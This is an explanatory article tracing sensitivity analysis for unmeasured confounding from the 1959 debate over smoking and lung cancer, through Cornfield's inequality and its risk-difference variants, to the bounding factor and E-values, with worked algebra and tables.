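# Sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding, from the 1959 smoking debate to E-values

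## What is a hidden confounder, and why did it matter in the smoking debate?

Sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding is a family of statistical calculations that estimate how much a factor missing from a study could have distorted its result. Epidemiologists, who study how disease is distributed in populations, particularly need it because they often cannot run experiments and must infer causes from how people already live. The calculations date back to a 1950s dispute over cigarettes and lung cancer. By the end of that decade, almost everyone accepted that smokers got the disease far more often than non-smokers, but statisticians disagreed about why. The most eminent sceptic, R. A. Fisher, who had done much to develop the modern theory of experiments, thought an inherited trait might lead the same people both to smoke and to fall ill.

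### An association that disappears

Epidemiologists call the suspected cause the exposure and the suspected effect the outcome. The risk of an outcome is the share of a group who develop it over a stated period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers follow 1,000 coffee drinkers and 1,000 people who never drink coffee for several decades, and that 82 of the coffee drinkers and 28 of the others develop lung cancer. The risks are 8.2% and 2.8%. The risk ratio is the first risk divided by the second, about 2.9. The risk difference is the first minus the second, 5.4 percentage points, or 54 extra cases per 1,000 coffee drinkers.

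Now suppose the researchers also asked everyone about smoking, and split the table accordingly.

| Group | Coffee drinkers: cases / people | Risk | Non-drinkers: cases / people | Risk | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 82 / 1,000 | 8.2% | 28 / 1,000 | 2.8% | 2.9 |
| Smokers | 80 / 800 | 10% | 20 / 200 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Non-smokers | 2 / 200 | 1% | 8 / 800 | 1% | 1.0 |

Coffee makes no difference to the risk among smokers or among non-smokers. The association in the top row arises only because 80% of the coffee drinkers smoke, compared with 20% of the others. Smoking is a confounder here, meaning a factor that affects the outcome, is unevenly spread between exposed and unexposed people, and is not a result of the exposure. The last condition is needed because, if coffee led people to smoke, smoking would be one of the ways coffee caused cancer, and comparing smokers only with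 smokers would hide that effect.

If the questionnaire had left out smoking, the researchers would have had only the top row, and nothing in it would have shown that smoking was distorting the ratio. They would have got the same ratio of 2.9 from a study ten times as large, with a narrower margin of error, or from a study in another town where coffee and cigarettes went together to the same degree. Distortion by a factor that a study did not record or adjust for is called unmeasured confounding.

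### What random assignment does

Suppose instead that the researchers could draw 1,000 of the 2,000 names from a hat, make those people drink coffee and keep everyone else off it. Since half of the 2,000 smoke, each group would get about 500 smokers. In 19 out of 20 draws, the coffee group would contain between 478 and 522. Even at the edge of that range, the imbalance in smoking would create a false risk ratio of only about 1.07. The same reasoning applies to diet, temperament, genes and any other trait, recorded or not, because the draw doesn't depend on any of them. Random assignment therefore removes confounding on average. Chance differences remain, but a statistician can calculate how large they are likely to be, and adding participants makes them smaller.

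Fisher (1958), in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, listed three possibilities when two things, A and B, go together: A causes B, B causes A, or something else, X, causes both. Assigning A at random rules out the second and third "at a blow", because the experimenter knows that the dice or the table of random numbers caused A. Without random assignment, both remain possible, and anyone who claims that A causes B ought at least to make every effort to exclude them.

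Nobody could randomly assign people to smoke or not to smoke. Fisher said this would mean forbidding a thousand teenagers ever to smoke and compelling a thousand others to smoke at least thirty cigarettes a day, and he did not blame the medical investigators for not doing it. The epidemiologist Abraham Lilienfeld, who was on the other side of the debate, agreed that it was a problem. In *The Case Against the Cigarette*, Lilienfeld (1962) wrote that such a trial would have to begin before the participants reached their teens and follow them for years, and was "quite impractical" even though some investigators would accept nothing less. He saw slightly more hope in a trial that randomly assigned some smokers to stop. He thought it had a small chance of success, but wanted someone to find out whether it was feasible.

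### The evidence by 1959

Researchers therefore had to observe people who had chosen for themselves whether to smoke, and they did so in two ways. One was the case-control study, which starts from the outcome and looks back. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) had interviewers question 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals about their smoking, along with 709 patients who had other diseases, matched by sex and age. Each group included 649 men, of whom 2 of the lung cancer patients (0.3%) and 27 of the comparison patients (4.2%) had never been smokers. Among the men who smoked, 26% of the cancer patients smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 14% of the others.

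Researchers cannot measure the risk of lung cancer directly with a design like this, because they decide how many sick people to include, but they can calculate the odds of having smoked in each group. For Doll and Hill's men, those odds differ by a factor of about 14, though this figure is rough because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers. When a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. Stanev (2009), in *Epidemiologic Causation*, counts this approximation among the tools that the American biostatistician Jerome Cornfield used to confront the sceptics.

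A cohort study records exposure first, then follows people to see who develops the disease. The American Cancer Society followed 187,783 white men aged fifty to sixty-nine for 44 months. According to Lilienfeld, lung cancer killed 12.8 per 100,000 a year among men who had never smoked cigarettes and 127.2 among those who had. The smokers' rate was almost ten times as high, a difference of about 114 deaths per 100,000 a year.

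The risk ratio and the risk difference can rank the same findings in opposite orders. Poole's *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* reports that coronary artery disease in this cohort killed 879 smokers and 516 non-smokers per 100,000 a year. The ratio is 1.7, far below the ratio for lung cancer, but the difference is 363 deaths, several times the difference for lung cancer. Lung cancer was the strong case against cigarettes when measured by ratio, and most of the argument about hidden causes used ratios.

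By 1959, case-control and cohort studies agreed that smoking was associated with lung cancer. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports that Cornfield's group worked with a risk ratio of about nine for smokers against non-smokers and about sixty for heavy smokers. The agreement between designs removed some doubts. For example, patients who already have cancer may misremember or exaggerate how much they smoked, but a diagnosis cannot influence what men in a cohort study say about their habits years before anyone falls ill. Confounding was still possible, because a factor that made people both smoke and develop cancer would raise the ratio in both kinds of study.

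### Fisher's common cause

Fisher had read that nineteen investigations in different countries confirmed Doll and Hill's result, and he accepted that the studies agreed. But he replied that they only repeated evidence of the same kind, and that the question was whether evidence of that kind could ever be sufficient. He was right on the narrow point about repetition, because studies that repeat a confounded comparison also repeat its confounding, as the table on coffee shows.

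Fisher then considered the two remaining possibilities, the first being that lung cancer might in a sense cause smoking. A pre-cancerous condition with slight chronic inflammation exists for years before the disease appears, and people reach for a cigarette when something irritates them. Fisher did not think anyone could rule this out, but he considered a common cause more likely, and "the obvious common cause to think of is the genotype", a person's genetic make-up. Researchers now call this genetic confounding. *Genetic sensitivity analysis*, a recent paper on how to adjust for it, traces the concept to this controversy.

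The proposal needs two links, one from genes to smoking and one from genes to lung cancer. Fisher (1958), in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, supported the first with data on German male twins. Identical twins share a genotype and fraternal twins share only part of one, so if genes influence smoking, identical twins should have more similar smoking habits. The data fit this prediction, with habits differing distinctly in 12 of 51 identical pairs (24%) and 16 of 31 fraternal pairs (about half). A writer in *New Scientist* objected that identical twins may simply copy each other. Fisher (1959), in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, answered with a second set of twins, mostly female, some of whom had grown up apart. Smoking habits differed in 4 of 27 identical pairs separated at or near birth and in 5 of 26 raised together. The samples are small, but they provide no evidence that imitation explained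 the similarity.

There was less evidence for the second link, from genes to lung cancer. Fisher pointed out that inbred strains of mice almost always differ in how often they get cancer, at what age and of what type, and that in humans the gene for blood group A raises the risk of stomach cancer. These facts make it plausible that genes affect the risk of lung cancer, but they don't show that the genes which incline people to smoke also raise that risk, let alone ninefold. Geneticists could not test this directly in the 1950s. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, a study of identical twins of whom only one smoked came as late as 1996.

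The hypothesis was strong because it could explain much of the other evidence. Heavy smokers had more lung cancer than light smokers, and people who quit had less than those who carried on. Most readers took both facts as separate confirmation that smoke causes the disease, but Fisher considered them "only reiteration of the main association to be explained". If a genotype inclines people to smoke, those with a stronger inclination may smoke more, and those who manage to quit may have had a weaker inclination to begin with. Pipe and cigar smokers had low rates of lung cancer, which was harder to explain if tobacco smoke was the cause, but would make sense if different kinds of men took up pipes than took up cigarettes.

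Fisher put most weight on inhaling. If smoke in the lung causes cancer, inhalers should get cancer more often. He obtained Doll and Hill's original counts and compared inhalers with non-inhalers who smoked about the same number of cigarettes a day, which is the same operation as splitting the coffee table by smoking. He found 399 inhalers among the male cancer patients, but the proportion among non-inhalers had led him to expect about 445. Inhaling looked mildly protective. This was a fair objection to the causal theory as it stood in 1950, but three later studies found more lung cancer among inhalers. Lilienfeld thought these studies were a suitable answer, though he could not explain why Doll and Hill's data were different.

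The rise in lung cancer over time was harder for a genetic theory to explain. Lilienfeld reports that the age-adjusted death rate from lung cancer in the United States rose from 3.8 per 100,000 in 1930 to 31.0 in 1956, and a population's genes do not change that fast. Fisher conceded the point but denied that it mattered, because one cause might explain why smokers differ from non-smokers in any given year and another why everybody's rate was climbing. He added that over fifty years smoking had spread much more among women than among men, while lung cancer had risen faster in men. That rejoinder is weak. He himself described the alleged effect as coming "after a long interval", so the women who had taken up cigarettes more recently would have had less time to fall ill. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* judges that the trend over time did more than any other evidence to discredit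 the genetic hypothesis, but that only a randomised trial running from youth into old age could strictly have refuted it.

Fisher offered the common cause "as requiring investigation" and did not claim to have shown that genes were responsible. He complained that committees and journals had announced a conclusion while alternative explanations, as he wrote to the *British Medical Journal* in 1957, "still await exclusion". Bradford Hill had told him early on that the association did not prove causation, but that he could see no other explanation. Fisher thought the twins showed that the choice was "not so narrow as has been thought". He was correct that the studies of the time could not exclude a common cause, because none had assigned smoking at random or compared smokers and non-smokers of the same genotype.

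### A factor without a name

The natural response to a proposed confounder is to measure it. Several researchers had looked for differences between smokers and other people, and Lilienfeld lists their findings. Smokers drank more alcohol and black coffee, changed jobs more often, took part in more athletics, and more often had a parent with high blood pressure or heart disease. He judged all of these differences too small to account for the association with lung cancer. Each factor ruled out this way made a common cause of smoking and lung cancer somewhat less plausible.

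But the search for such factors has no end. As Lilienfeld admitted, investigators may miss the factor that matters "because we just do not know what to look for". When one factor is ruled out, a critic can propose another or decline to name any. Fisher pointed to the genotype as a whole rather than a particular gene, so epidemiologists had nothing to record and adjust for. Zwahlen considers this unmeasured X the most difficult challenge Cornfield's group faced, harder than complaints about faulty diagnosis or badly chosen patients, which researchers could at least investigate. A reply had to hold for every possible X, including those nobody had thought of, so it had to establish something true of any such factor. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues derived a constraint on X from the size of the association.

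## How strong would a hidden cause of lung cancer have had to be?

If smoking does not cause lung cancer, a hidden factor can give smokers more of it only by being more common among them. The extra cases must then all come from the extra people with the factor, so a large difference in cancer rates requires a large difference in how common the factor is. Cornfield and colleagues expressed this as an inequality that can be proved in a few lines of school algebra. They put the proof in an appendix, which Schield (1999) reprints in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*. They half apologised for it, calling the result "rather obvious", but wrote that someone had suggested that epidemiologists preferred ratios by instinct and could give no reason for it.

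### From weighted averages to an inequality

Suppose that a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have a factor X. People without X have a risk r of lung cancer, and people with X have R times that risk. Suppose also that smoking itself has no effect, so a smoker and a non-smoker have the same risk if both have X or both lack it.

The risk in each group is an average of the two risks, weighted by the share of people who run each:

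Risk among smokers = p₁ × Rr + (1 − p₁) × r = r × [1 + p₁(R − 1)]

Risk among non-smokers = p₀ × Rr + (1 − p₀) × r = r × [1 + p₀(R − 1)]

Researchers who never recorded X would see only these two totals. When they divide the smokers' risk by the non-smokers', r cancels and leaves the apparent risk ratio, A:

A = [1 + p₁(R − 1)] / [1 + p₀(R − 1)]

Multiply both sides by the denominator and subtract 1 from each:

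p₁(R − 1) = A × p₀(R − 1) + (A − 1)

Then divide both sides by p₀(R − 1):

p₁/p₀ = A + (A − 1) / [p₀(R − 1)]

A and R are both greater than 1, so the last term is positive, and p₁/p₀ must be greater than A. This is Cornfield's inequality. A two-valued factor that produces a risk ratio all by itself must be more unevenly spread between exposed and unexposed people than the disease is. (The 1959 appendix has a longer expression in place of the last term, but the argument is the same.)

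Smoking was four times as common among the invented coffee drinkers as among other people, 80% against 20%, and it multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 10. The equation gives 4 = 2.93 + 1.07, where 2.93 is the false risk ratio for coffee. The remaining 1.07 arises because some people who don't smoke also get lung cancer, which lowers the risk ratio for coffee. This remainder approaches zero only when X is so powerful that practically nobody gets the disease without it.

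### What a ninefold ratio requires

For a risk ratio of nine, the equation becomes p₁ = 9p₀ + 8/(R − 1). The table shows the share of smokers who would need to have X, depending on how common X is among non-smokers and how much it multiplies the risk.

| Share of non-smokers with X | X multiplies risk by 10 | by 20 | by 50 | by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 51% | 25% | 17% |
| 5% | impossible | 87% | 61% | 53% |
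| 10% | impossible | impossible | impossible | 98% |

If 5% of non-smokers have a factor that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 20, then 87% of smokers must have it to explain the association, about seventeen times the share among non-smokers. If the factor instead multiplies the risk by 10, it cannot explain the association, because the apparent risk ratio would be only 6.9 even if every smoker had it. A tenfold factor could explain the association only if fewer than about 1.2% of non-smokers had it and almost every smoker did.

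The inequality also rules out any X that more than one in nine non-smokers has, however large R is, because X would have to be nine times as common among smokers, and that would be more than 100% of them. Temperament, social class and diet were all popular candidates, but most versions of them describe far more than a ninth of non-smokers.

Suppose half of all men smoke, and the hidden cause is a gene carried by 87% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers. Then about 95% of carriers smoke, compared with 12% of other men. Such a gene would nearly determine who smokes, as well as multiplying the risk of lung cancer by 20.

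As Fisher had argued, a common cause could produce the higher risk in heavy smokers, but it would have to be even stronger. Their risk of lung cancer was about sixty times that of non-smokers, so by the same algebra X would have to be present in fewer than one non-smoker in sixty. If 1% of non-smokers had it, X would have to multiply the risk of lung cancer almost 150 times.

### Hormone X

To illustrate the inequality, Cornfield and colleagues imagined that smokers had nine times the risk of lung cancer only because they produced a "hormone X". The share of hormone producers among smokers would then have to be at least nine times the share among non-smokers. If the ratio is considerably lower, "hormone X cannot account for the magnitude of the apparent effect". The example works only if smokers produce the hormone because of their constitution, not because they smoke.

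The statistician Paul Rosenbaum, whom Schield quotes, considered Cornfield's inequality an important conceptual advance. It replaces the warning that association does not imply causation, which applies equally to every observational study, with a number that depends on a particular study's findings. A stronger association needs a stronger hidden bias to explain it.

But the algebra doesn't rule out such a factor. The argument also needs the premise that nothing is distributed so unevenly between smokers and non-smokers while also affecting lung cancer that much. Cornfield and colleagues supplied this premise in their abstract, writing that no such agent "has been found or suggested". This was slightly unfair to Fisher, who had suggested a genotype, though he never estimated how common it was in either group. According to Zwahlen, Cornfield and colleagues also thought a suitable factor was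 very unlikely to be found in the future.

The statistician Samuel Greenhouse, in an encyclopedia entry excerpted on Schield's page about Cornfield, gives a reason to accept the premise and attributes it to Cornfield. If X were so powerful, researchers would probably have noticed its connection with smoking long before they noticed that smoking went with cancer. This is persuasive for anything a doctor or a questionnaire could pick up, but much less so for a genotype in 1959, about half a century before geneticists located a variant associated with both smoking and lung cancer. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, in a 2009 commentary excerpted on the same page, says more cautiously that such confounders can exist but that it is hard to come up with likely candidates. He adds that people have since turned the argument around to dismiss any risk ratio below about three, which Cornfield's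 group never proposed. More candidates could explain a small ratio, but that doesn't mean any of them is responsible for it.

The inequality alone did not refute Fisher's hypothesis, since he could have accepted the proof and still argued for an extraordinary genotype. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, therefore overstates its effect by writing that the 1959 paper dealt the hypothesis "a deathblow". Schield reports that Fisher never replied. Fisher's twin data showed that genes influence smoking, but not how common any particular genotype was among smokers. Schield notes that fraternal pairs had different smoking habits about twice as often as identical pairs, and compares that ratio with the ratio of nine that the inequality requires, but he admits in a bracket that this is the wrong comparison.

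The 1959 paper also had arguments that didn't depend on the strength of X. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic and another prominent sceptic, had argued that the cohort studies might have enrolled unusually healthy non-smokers. According to Zwahlen, the paper replied that the association with lung cancer grew stronger in the later years of the study. If the way researchers chose participants had created the difference, the death rates of smokers and non-smokers should have drawn closer together over time. Zwahlen sees the whole paper as an informal version of a Bayesian calculation, which compares how probable each piece of evidence would be if smoking caused cancer with how probable it would be if it did not. On this reading, the inequality made one rival hypothesis harder to defend, and the rest of the case for causation depended on other evidence.

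### Bad temper

Lilienfeld, one of the paper's six authors, had collected data that can be used to test a real candidate for the hidden cause. In a separate study published the same year, he compared emotional traits in 903 smokers and 903 non-smokers. As Poole recounts, the trait most strongly associated with smoking was a very frequent urge to smash things without cause. Eighteen smokers and seven non-smokers reported it, so it was 2.6 times as common in smokers.

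The biostatistician Irwin Bross later named it "the bad temper variable". He was replying to K. A. Brownlee, who was still arguing for Fisher's hypothesis in a 1965 review of the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking. For that report, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a committee combined seven cohort studies and found that smokers died of lung cancer 10.8 times as often as non-smokers. The ratios in the individual studies ranged from 4.9 to 20.2. A summary of 25 case-control studies gave a lower odds ratio of 5.4, still about twice 2.6.

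Bad temper therefore could not have produced the association, even if only bad-tempered people got lung cancer. If bad temper multiplied the risk of lung cancer by a more realistic 10, the equation gives an apparent risk ratio for smoking of only 1.10, because 98% of smokers didn't have the trait. The inequality made it much easier to deal with a named candidate like this one, because researchers could count the angry people in the two groups without having to find out whether angry people really get more lung cancer.

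### The condition on the other link

A confounder must be linked to both smoking and lung cancer, but the 1959 proof gives a minimum strength only for the link with smoking. It assumes that the confounder, X, raises the risk of lung cancer by some finite amount, without showing how large that amount must be.

X must also multiply the risk of the disease by at least as much as smoking appears to. The apparent risk ratio is largest when every smoker has X and no non-smoker does, and it then equals R. Any other distribution of X gives a smaller ratio.

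Poole complains that many authors have credited Cornfield's group with proving this condition, when the group "proved nothing" about it. By his account, the condition was only implicit in a 1967 paper by Bross, in a series of infinite values in a table, and James Schlesselman proved it in 1978. The mistake is understandable, because Cornfield and colleagues did assert in their abstract that the hypothetical agent would have to be "at least as strongly associated with lung cancer" as cigarettes. They were right, but their appendix proves a different condition. Later writers group the two conditions together, as Leppälä does under the name of the classical Cornfield inequalities. He also proves a version for odds ratios, which researchers cannot always safely convert to risk ratios.

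Both conditions are necessary, but a factor can meet them and still not explain the whole ninefold risk. Suppose X multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 10, and that 50% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have it. Its effect and its relative prevalence among smokers are then both tenfold, but the apparent risk ratio it produces is only 3.8. If smoking multiplied everyone's risk equally, it would have to account for the remaining factor of about 2.4. Statisticians later combined a confounder's links with the exposure and the disease in a single formula, the bounding factor, which gives the largest apparent risk ratio that a confounder of stated strength can produce.

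The example also shows that a hidden cause could explain part of the association even if it can't explain all of it. Cornfield's group assumed that smoking had no effect, because that was the claim they were attacking. Someone who accepted their conclusion could still think the true effect of smoking was well below ninefold.

### Did they dismiss the wrong measure?

In 1959 the inequality also served to justify measuring the effect of smoking with ratios. Berkson had compared death rates by their differences and found that smokers died more often of many diseases. He thought this made a causal explanation hard to believe, and asked, "What disease does cigarette smoking not cause?" Poole gives lung cancer death rates in the American Cancer Society cohort of 104 per 100,000 a year for smokers and 10 for non-smokers, slightly lower than the rates Lilienfeld quoted but with a similar ratio. Lung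 cancer stood out with a ratio of 10.7, against 1.7 for coronary artery disease, but coronary disease accounted for almost four times as many extra deaths, 363 against 94 per 100,000 a year. If ratios were the proper measure for judging causes, Berkson's objection would largely disappear.

Cornfield and colleagues argued that they were. Their appendix subtracts the non-smokers' risk from the smokers', which gives

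Risk difference = (p₁ − p₀) × (Rr − r)

where the second bracket is the amount that X adds to a person's risk. They remarked that this "leads to no useful conclusion" about how unevenly X must be spread, and stopped.

Poole thinks they should have gone one step further. The second bracket is the amount that X adds to a person's risk. It can't exceed 1, or 100 percentage points, so p₁ − p₀ must be at least as large as the risk difference. By the same reasoning, p₁ − p₀ can't exceed 1, so the second bracket must also be at least as large as the risk difference. Poole wrote in 2010 that nobody appeared to have proved this second condition formally, but Schield had derived it in 1999 and taught it to introductory statistics students. One of his classroom examples compares a city hospital where 3% of patients die with a rural one where 2% do. The death rate is 2.6 percentage points higher among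 patients who arrive in poor condition than among those who arrive in good condition. That exceeds the one-point gap between the hospitals, so the patients' condition could explain the gap, though Schield warned his students that passing the test doesn't prove that it does.

A hidden factor therefore has to meet four thresholds. The figures below are for the 44 months of the American Cancer Society study, over which the risk difference was about 0.34 percentage points for lung cancer and 1.3 for coronary disease.

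| If X explains the whole association | Lung cancer | Coronary disease |
|---|---|---|
| X is more common in smokers by a factor above | 10.7 | 1.7 |
| X multiplies the risk of the disease by more than | 10.7 | 1.7 |
| X is more common in smokers by at least | 0.34 points | 1.3 points |
| X adds to the risk of the disease at least | 0.34 points | 1.3 points |

The 1959 paper's position is reasonable for lung cancer. Almost any trait that differs between smokers and non-smokers will differ by at least a third of a percentage point, so the difference conditions rule out almost no confounders. They become useful when the outcome is common. Poole cites a study of wound healing with risks of 88% and 34% in the two groups, a modest risk ratio of 2.6. A confounder that explained this result would have to be at least 55 percentage points more common in one group than in the other, and few candidate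 confounders differ that much.

Poole also criticizes the paper's two other arguments for ratios. The first is that other causes of a disease lower the apparent risk ratio of the agent under study. Cornfield's group proved this by assuming that the ratio is smaller among people exposed to the other cause, which is almost what they wanted to show. The second argument concerns misdiagnosis. Suppose the true risks are 2% and 1%, and doctors wrongly diagnose the disease in 2% of healthy people in both groups. The recorded risks become 3.96% and 2.98%, so the risk ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.3, while the difference hardly changes. Cornfield's group listed the drop in the ratio as an advantage of using it. Poole reasonably replies that a measure is better if misdiagnosis hardly affects it.

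### Bad temper and heart disease

Poole's most serious criticism is that the preference for ratios may have led to mistakes. Lilienfeld saw that bad temper was too evenly spread between smokers and nonsmokers to explain the ratio for lung cancer, but he thought a trait of that kind "might be sufficient" to explain the links with peptic ulcer and coronary disease. By the ratio test he was right about coronary disease, because bad temper was 2.6 times as common in smokers and their risk of coronary death was 1.7 times as high. The difference test rules this explanation out, because bad temper was 1.2 percentage points more common in smokers (2.0% against 0.8%) and the risk difference for coronary death was larger, at 1.3 points.

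Ding and VanderWeele (2014), in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, admire this observation but point out that the margin is small. Chance could easily explain a gap between 1.2 and 1.3. In a ten-year study of British doctors, the risk difference for coronary disease was also 1.2 points, which would not exclude bad temper. The result also depends on the length of follow-up. Over a single year, the risk difference in the American cohort was about 0.36 points, which would not have excluded bad temper either.

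These objections weaken the test more than the conclusion. Poole drew a threshold from the equation that Cornfield's group set aside, but the equation also gives the size of the effect a hidden cause would need. If bad temper was 1.2 percentage points more common in smokers and produced a 1.2-point gap in coronary deaths among the British doctors, it must have raised a man's risk by about 98 points. Nearly every doctor who often felt like smashing things would have had to die of coronary disease within ten years. Even if Lilienfeld's small counts understated the excess of bad temper by a factor of three, the trait would have had to add more than 30 points.

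The ratio equation supports the same conclusion. With Lilienfeld's counts and a risk ratio of 1.7, bad temper would have had to multiply the risk of coronary death by roughly 100. Poole's claim that the risk differences would have shown "what the risk ratios could not" is therefore true of the simple inequalities but not of the algebra behind them. Anyone in 1959 who had put both prevalences into the paper's formula could have ruled out bad temper as a cause of the heart disease figures, using either risk ratios or risk differences.

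Poole conjectures that the oversight delayed agreement that smoking causes coronary disease. The official verdict did come slowly. The 1964 report to the Surgeon General called the causal significance of the association unclear. Later reports said that the evidence "strongly suggests" a causal relation (1967) and that smoking "can contribute to" the disease (1968), and through most of the 1970s they called smoking a "risk factor". The Surgeon General did not state without qualification that smoking was a cause until 1979. The 1959 paper had said that the evidence for other diseases seemed weaker "simply because the effects are smaller", but they were smaller only when measured as ratios.

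This chronology is compatible with the conjecture but is only weak evidence for it. Poole doesn't identify a committee member who hesitated because of the ratio test. The calculation also rules out only one answer to one question, whereas Lilienfeld was worried about emotional make-up in general, and a wish to smash things is an extreme sign of that. Suppose a broader trait, such as chronic tension, had been present in 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. It could have explained the whole association with coronary disease by raising the risk of death over the 44 months from 1.2% to about 7.9%. That is a strong effect, but arithmetic alone could not have ruled it out. A doctor who doubted the coronary evidence in 1964 had better grounds than one who doubted the lung cancer evidence, whichever measure they used.

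### Stronger conditions, and a partial defence of the ratio

Ding and VanderWeele derive a stronger condition from the difference equation by considering both links at once. The risk difference is the product of two numbers, the excess of X among smokers and the amount that X adds to a person's risk, so the larger of the two must be at least the square root of the risk difference. Because risk differences are small fractions, their square roots are much larger. For a difference of 1.2 points, or 0.012, the square root is about 0.11, so at least one of the two links must reach about 11 points.

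They apply this to bad temper on the assumption that the trait has a stronger link with smoking than with coronary death. In that case its excess among smokers would have to be 11 points, about nine times what Lilienfeld found. (The paper puts the shortfall at more than 84 times, but only because it prints 0.012 as 0.012%.)

Ding and VanderWeele also relax the assumptions of the original proof. Cornfield's group assumed that smoking had no effect on people with X or on people without it. Ding and VanderWeele show that the condition on p₁/p₀ still holds if smoking harms some people and protects others, provided the effects average out to zero. The condition on the other link then applies to the group, smokers or non-smokers, in which X has the larger effect.

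A more important extension covers factors with more than two values. Fisher's candidate was the genotype, and even a single gene with two variants produces three genotypes, since a person can carry two copies of either variant or one of each. On the difference scale, every additional category makes a confounder harder to exclude. With three categories, the thresholds for the two links fall to half the risk difference, and the square-root condition also weakens. For lung cancer, with a risk difference of 0.094 points over one year, a three-valued genotype needs only one link of 2.2 points. This requirement probably rules out no genotype worth discussing.

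Ratios don't have this problem. Ding and VanderWeele build on a 2011 result by Wen-Chung Lee, who measured the link with smoking as the ratio of the highest odds of smoking in any category of the hidden cause to the lowest. The cause's links with smoking and with lung cancer must both be at least as large as the apparent risk ratio, A, and the larger must be at least (√A + √(A − 1))². For a ratio of nine, that is about 34. These thresholds hold for any number of categories, so they apply to Fisher's genotype as a whole and not just to a hypothetical hormone that people either produce or don't. Ding and VanderWeele conclude that the old preference for ratios in judging causes "may in fact have some basis", though not one that Cornfield's group gave.

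## What is an E-value, and how is it calculated?

A factor can meet both ratio conditions from the smoking debate and still explain only part of an association. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) derives a formula, called the bounding factor, that calculates the most a factor could explain from the strength of its links with the exposure and the outcome. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) uses this formula to define the E-value as the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured confounder must have with both the exposure and the outcome, if the two ratios are equal, to explain away an association.

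The new formula also removed three restrictions in the 1959 proof. Cornfield's group considered a single factor that a person either has or lacks. They assumed that it multiplied the risk of lung cancer by the same amount in smokers and non-smokers (in statistical terms, no interaction between the factor and the exposure). They also asked only whether the factor could explain the whole association, so their proof did not apply to the claim that smoking tripled the risk of lung cancer and a hidden factor accounted for the rest of the association.

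### The bounding factor

Two numbers describe the confounder. The first, RR_EU, measures how unevenly it is distributed between the exposed and unexposed groups. To calculate RR_EU, we divide the share of exposed people in each category of the confounder by the share of unexposed people in that category, then take the largest ratio.

RR_UD measures the confounder's effect on the outcome. Among exposed people, the risk ratio is the outcome risk in the confounder category with the highest risk divided by the risk in the category with the lowest. The ratio among unexposed people is calculated the same way, and RR_UD is the larger of the two.

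Both numbers are comparisons between people who are alike in everything the study adjusted for. If a study adjusted for education and income, a link between diet and the outcome counts only to the extent that education and income don't explain it.

The bounding factor, B, is the largest factor by which such a confounder can inflate a risk ratio:

B = RR_EU × RR_UD / (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

For a two-valued factor, this follows from the equation that gave Cornfield's inequality. If the exposure has no effect, the apparent risk ratio is

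A = [1 + p₁(R − 1)] / [1 + p₀(R − 1)]

As before, p₁ and p₀ are the shares of exposed and unexposed people with the factor, so p₁/p₀ is RR_EU, and R is RR_UD. Now keep both of these fixed and make the factor more common in both groups. A rises, because the background risk that everyone shares pulls the ratio towards 1, and it matters less when more people have the factor. But p₁ can't exceed 1, so A is largest when every exposed person has the factor. In that case p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 1/RR_EU, which gives

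A = RR_UD / [1 + (RR_UD − 1)/RR_EU]

Multiplying top and bottom by RR_EU turns this into the formula for B.

For example, a factor that doubles the risk and is twice as common among exposed people can produce a risk ratio of at most 2 × 2 / (2 + 2 − 1), or 1.33. If both numbers are ten instead of two, B is 5.3. The tenfold factor in the last section produced a smaller ratio, 3.8, because only half of the smokers had it.

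Cornfield's inequality is a special case of this formula. As RR_UD grows without limit, B approaches RR_EU, so a confounder can explain a risk ratio of nine only if RR_EU is more than nine. As RR_EU grows without limit, B approaches RR_UD, which gives the condition that Schlesselman proved in 1978. Each condition is therefore the requirement when the confounder's other link is infinitely strong, and any real confounder needs a stronger link than that. Ding and VanderWeele illustrate this with the American Cancer Society's risk ratio for smoking and lung cancer, 10.73. A confounder with both links equal to 10.73 just meets the two older conditions, but its bounding factor is 5.63, so smoking would still have to raise the risk by a factor of at least 10.73/5.63, or 1.9.

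VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) point out in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* that RR_EU measures how much more common the confounder is among exposed people than among unexposed people, not how much the confounder raises a person's chance of exposure. The two are easy to confuse and can differ a great deal. For the last section's imaginary gene, carried by 87% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers, RR_EU is about 17, but carriers are only about eight times as likely to smoke as other men.

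A researcher might also miscalculate RR_UD by using the whole population without separating exposed from unexposed people. Porotsky (2026) notes in the preprint *Inverse Confounding Analysis* that the ratio within one of the groups can be larger than the whole-population ratio, as it was in all three of his worked examples. The calculated B would then be too small.

### Many categories and many confounders

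Ding and VanderWeele prove the result for factors with more than two values, such as Fisher's genotype, by reducing it to the two-valued case. Suppose that people with zero, one or two copies of a gene variant have a 1%, 3% or 5% risk of lung cancer, whether or not they smoke. A hundred people with one copy will have three cases on average, the same as fifty people at 1% and fifty at 5%. We can therefore treat half of the people with one copy as having none and the other half as having two, without changing the expected number of cases. This leaves a two-valued factor that multiplies the risk by 5.

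Suppose also that 45% of smokers and 15% of non-smokers have one copy, and that 15% and 5% have two. RR_EU is then 3. After the move, 37.5% of smokers and 12.5% of non-smokers are in the top category, so the ratio is again 3. This ratio can never exceed RR_EU, because the people in the top category come from categories that are each at most RR_EU times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The two-valued formula for B therefore applies. Here B is 2.1 and the apparent risk ratio is 1.7.

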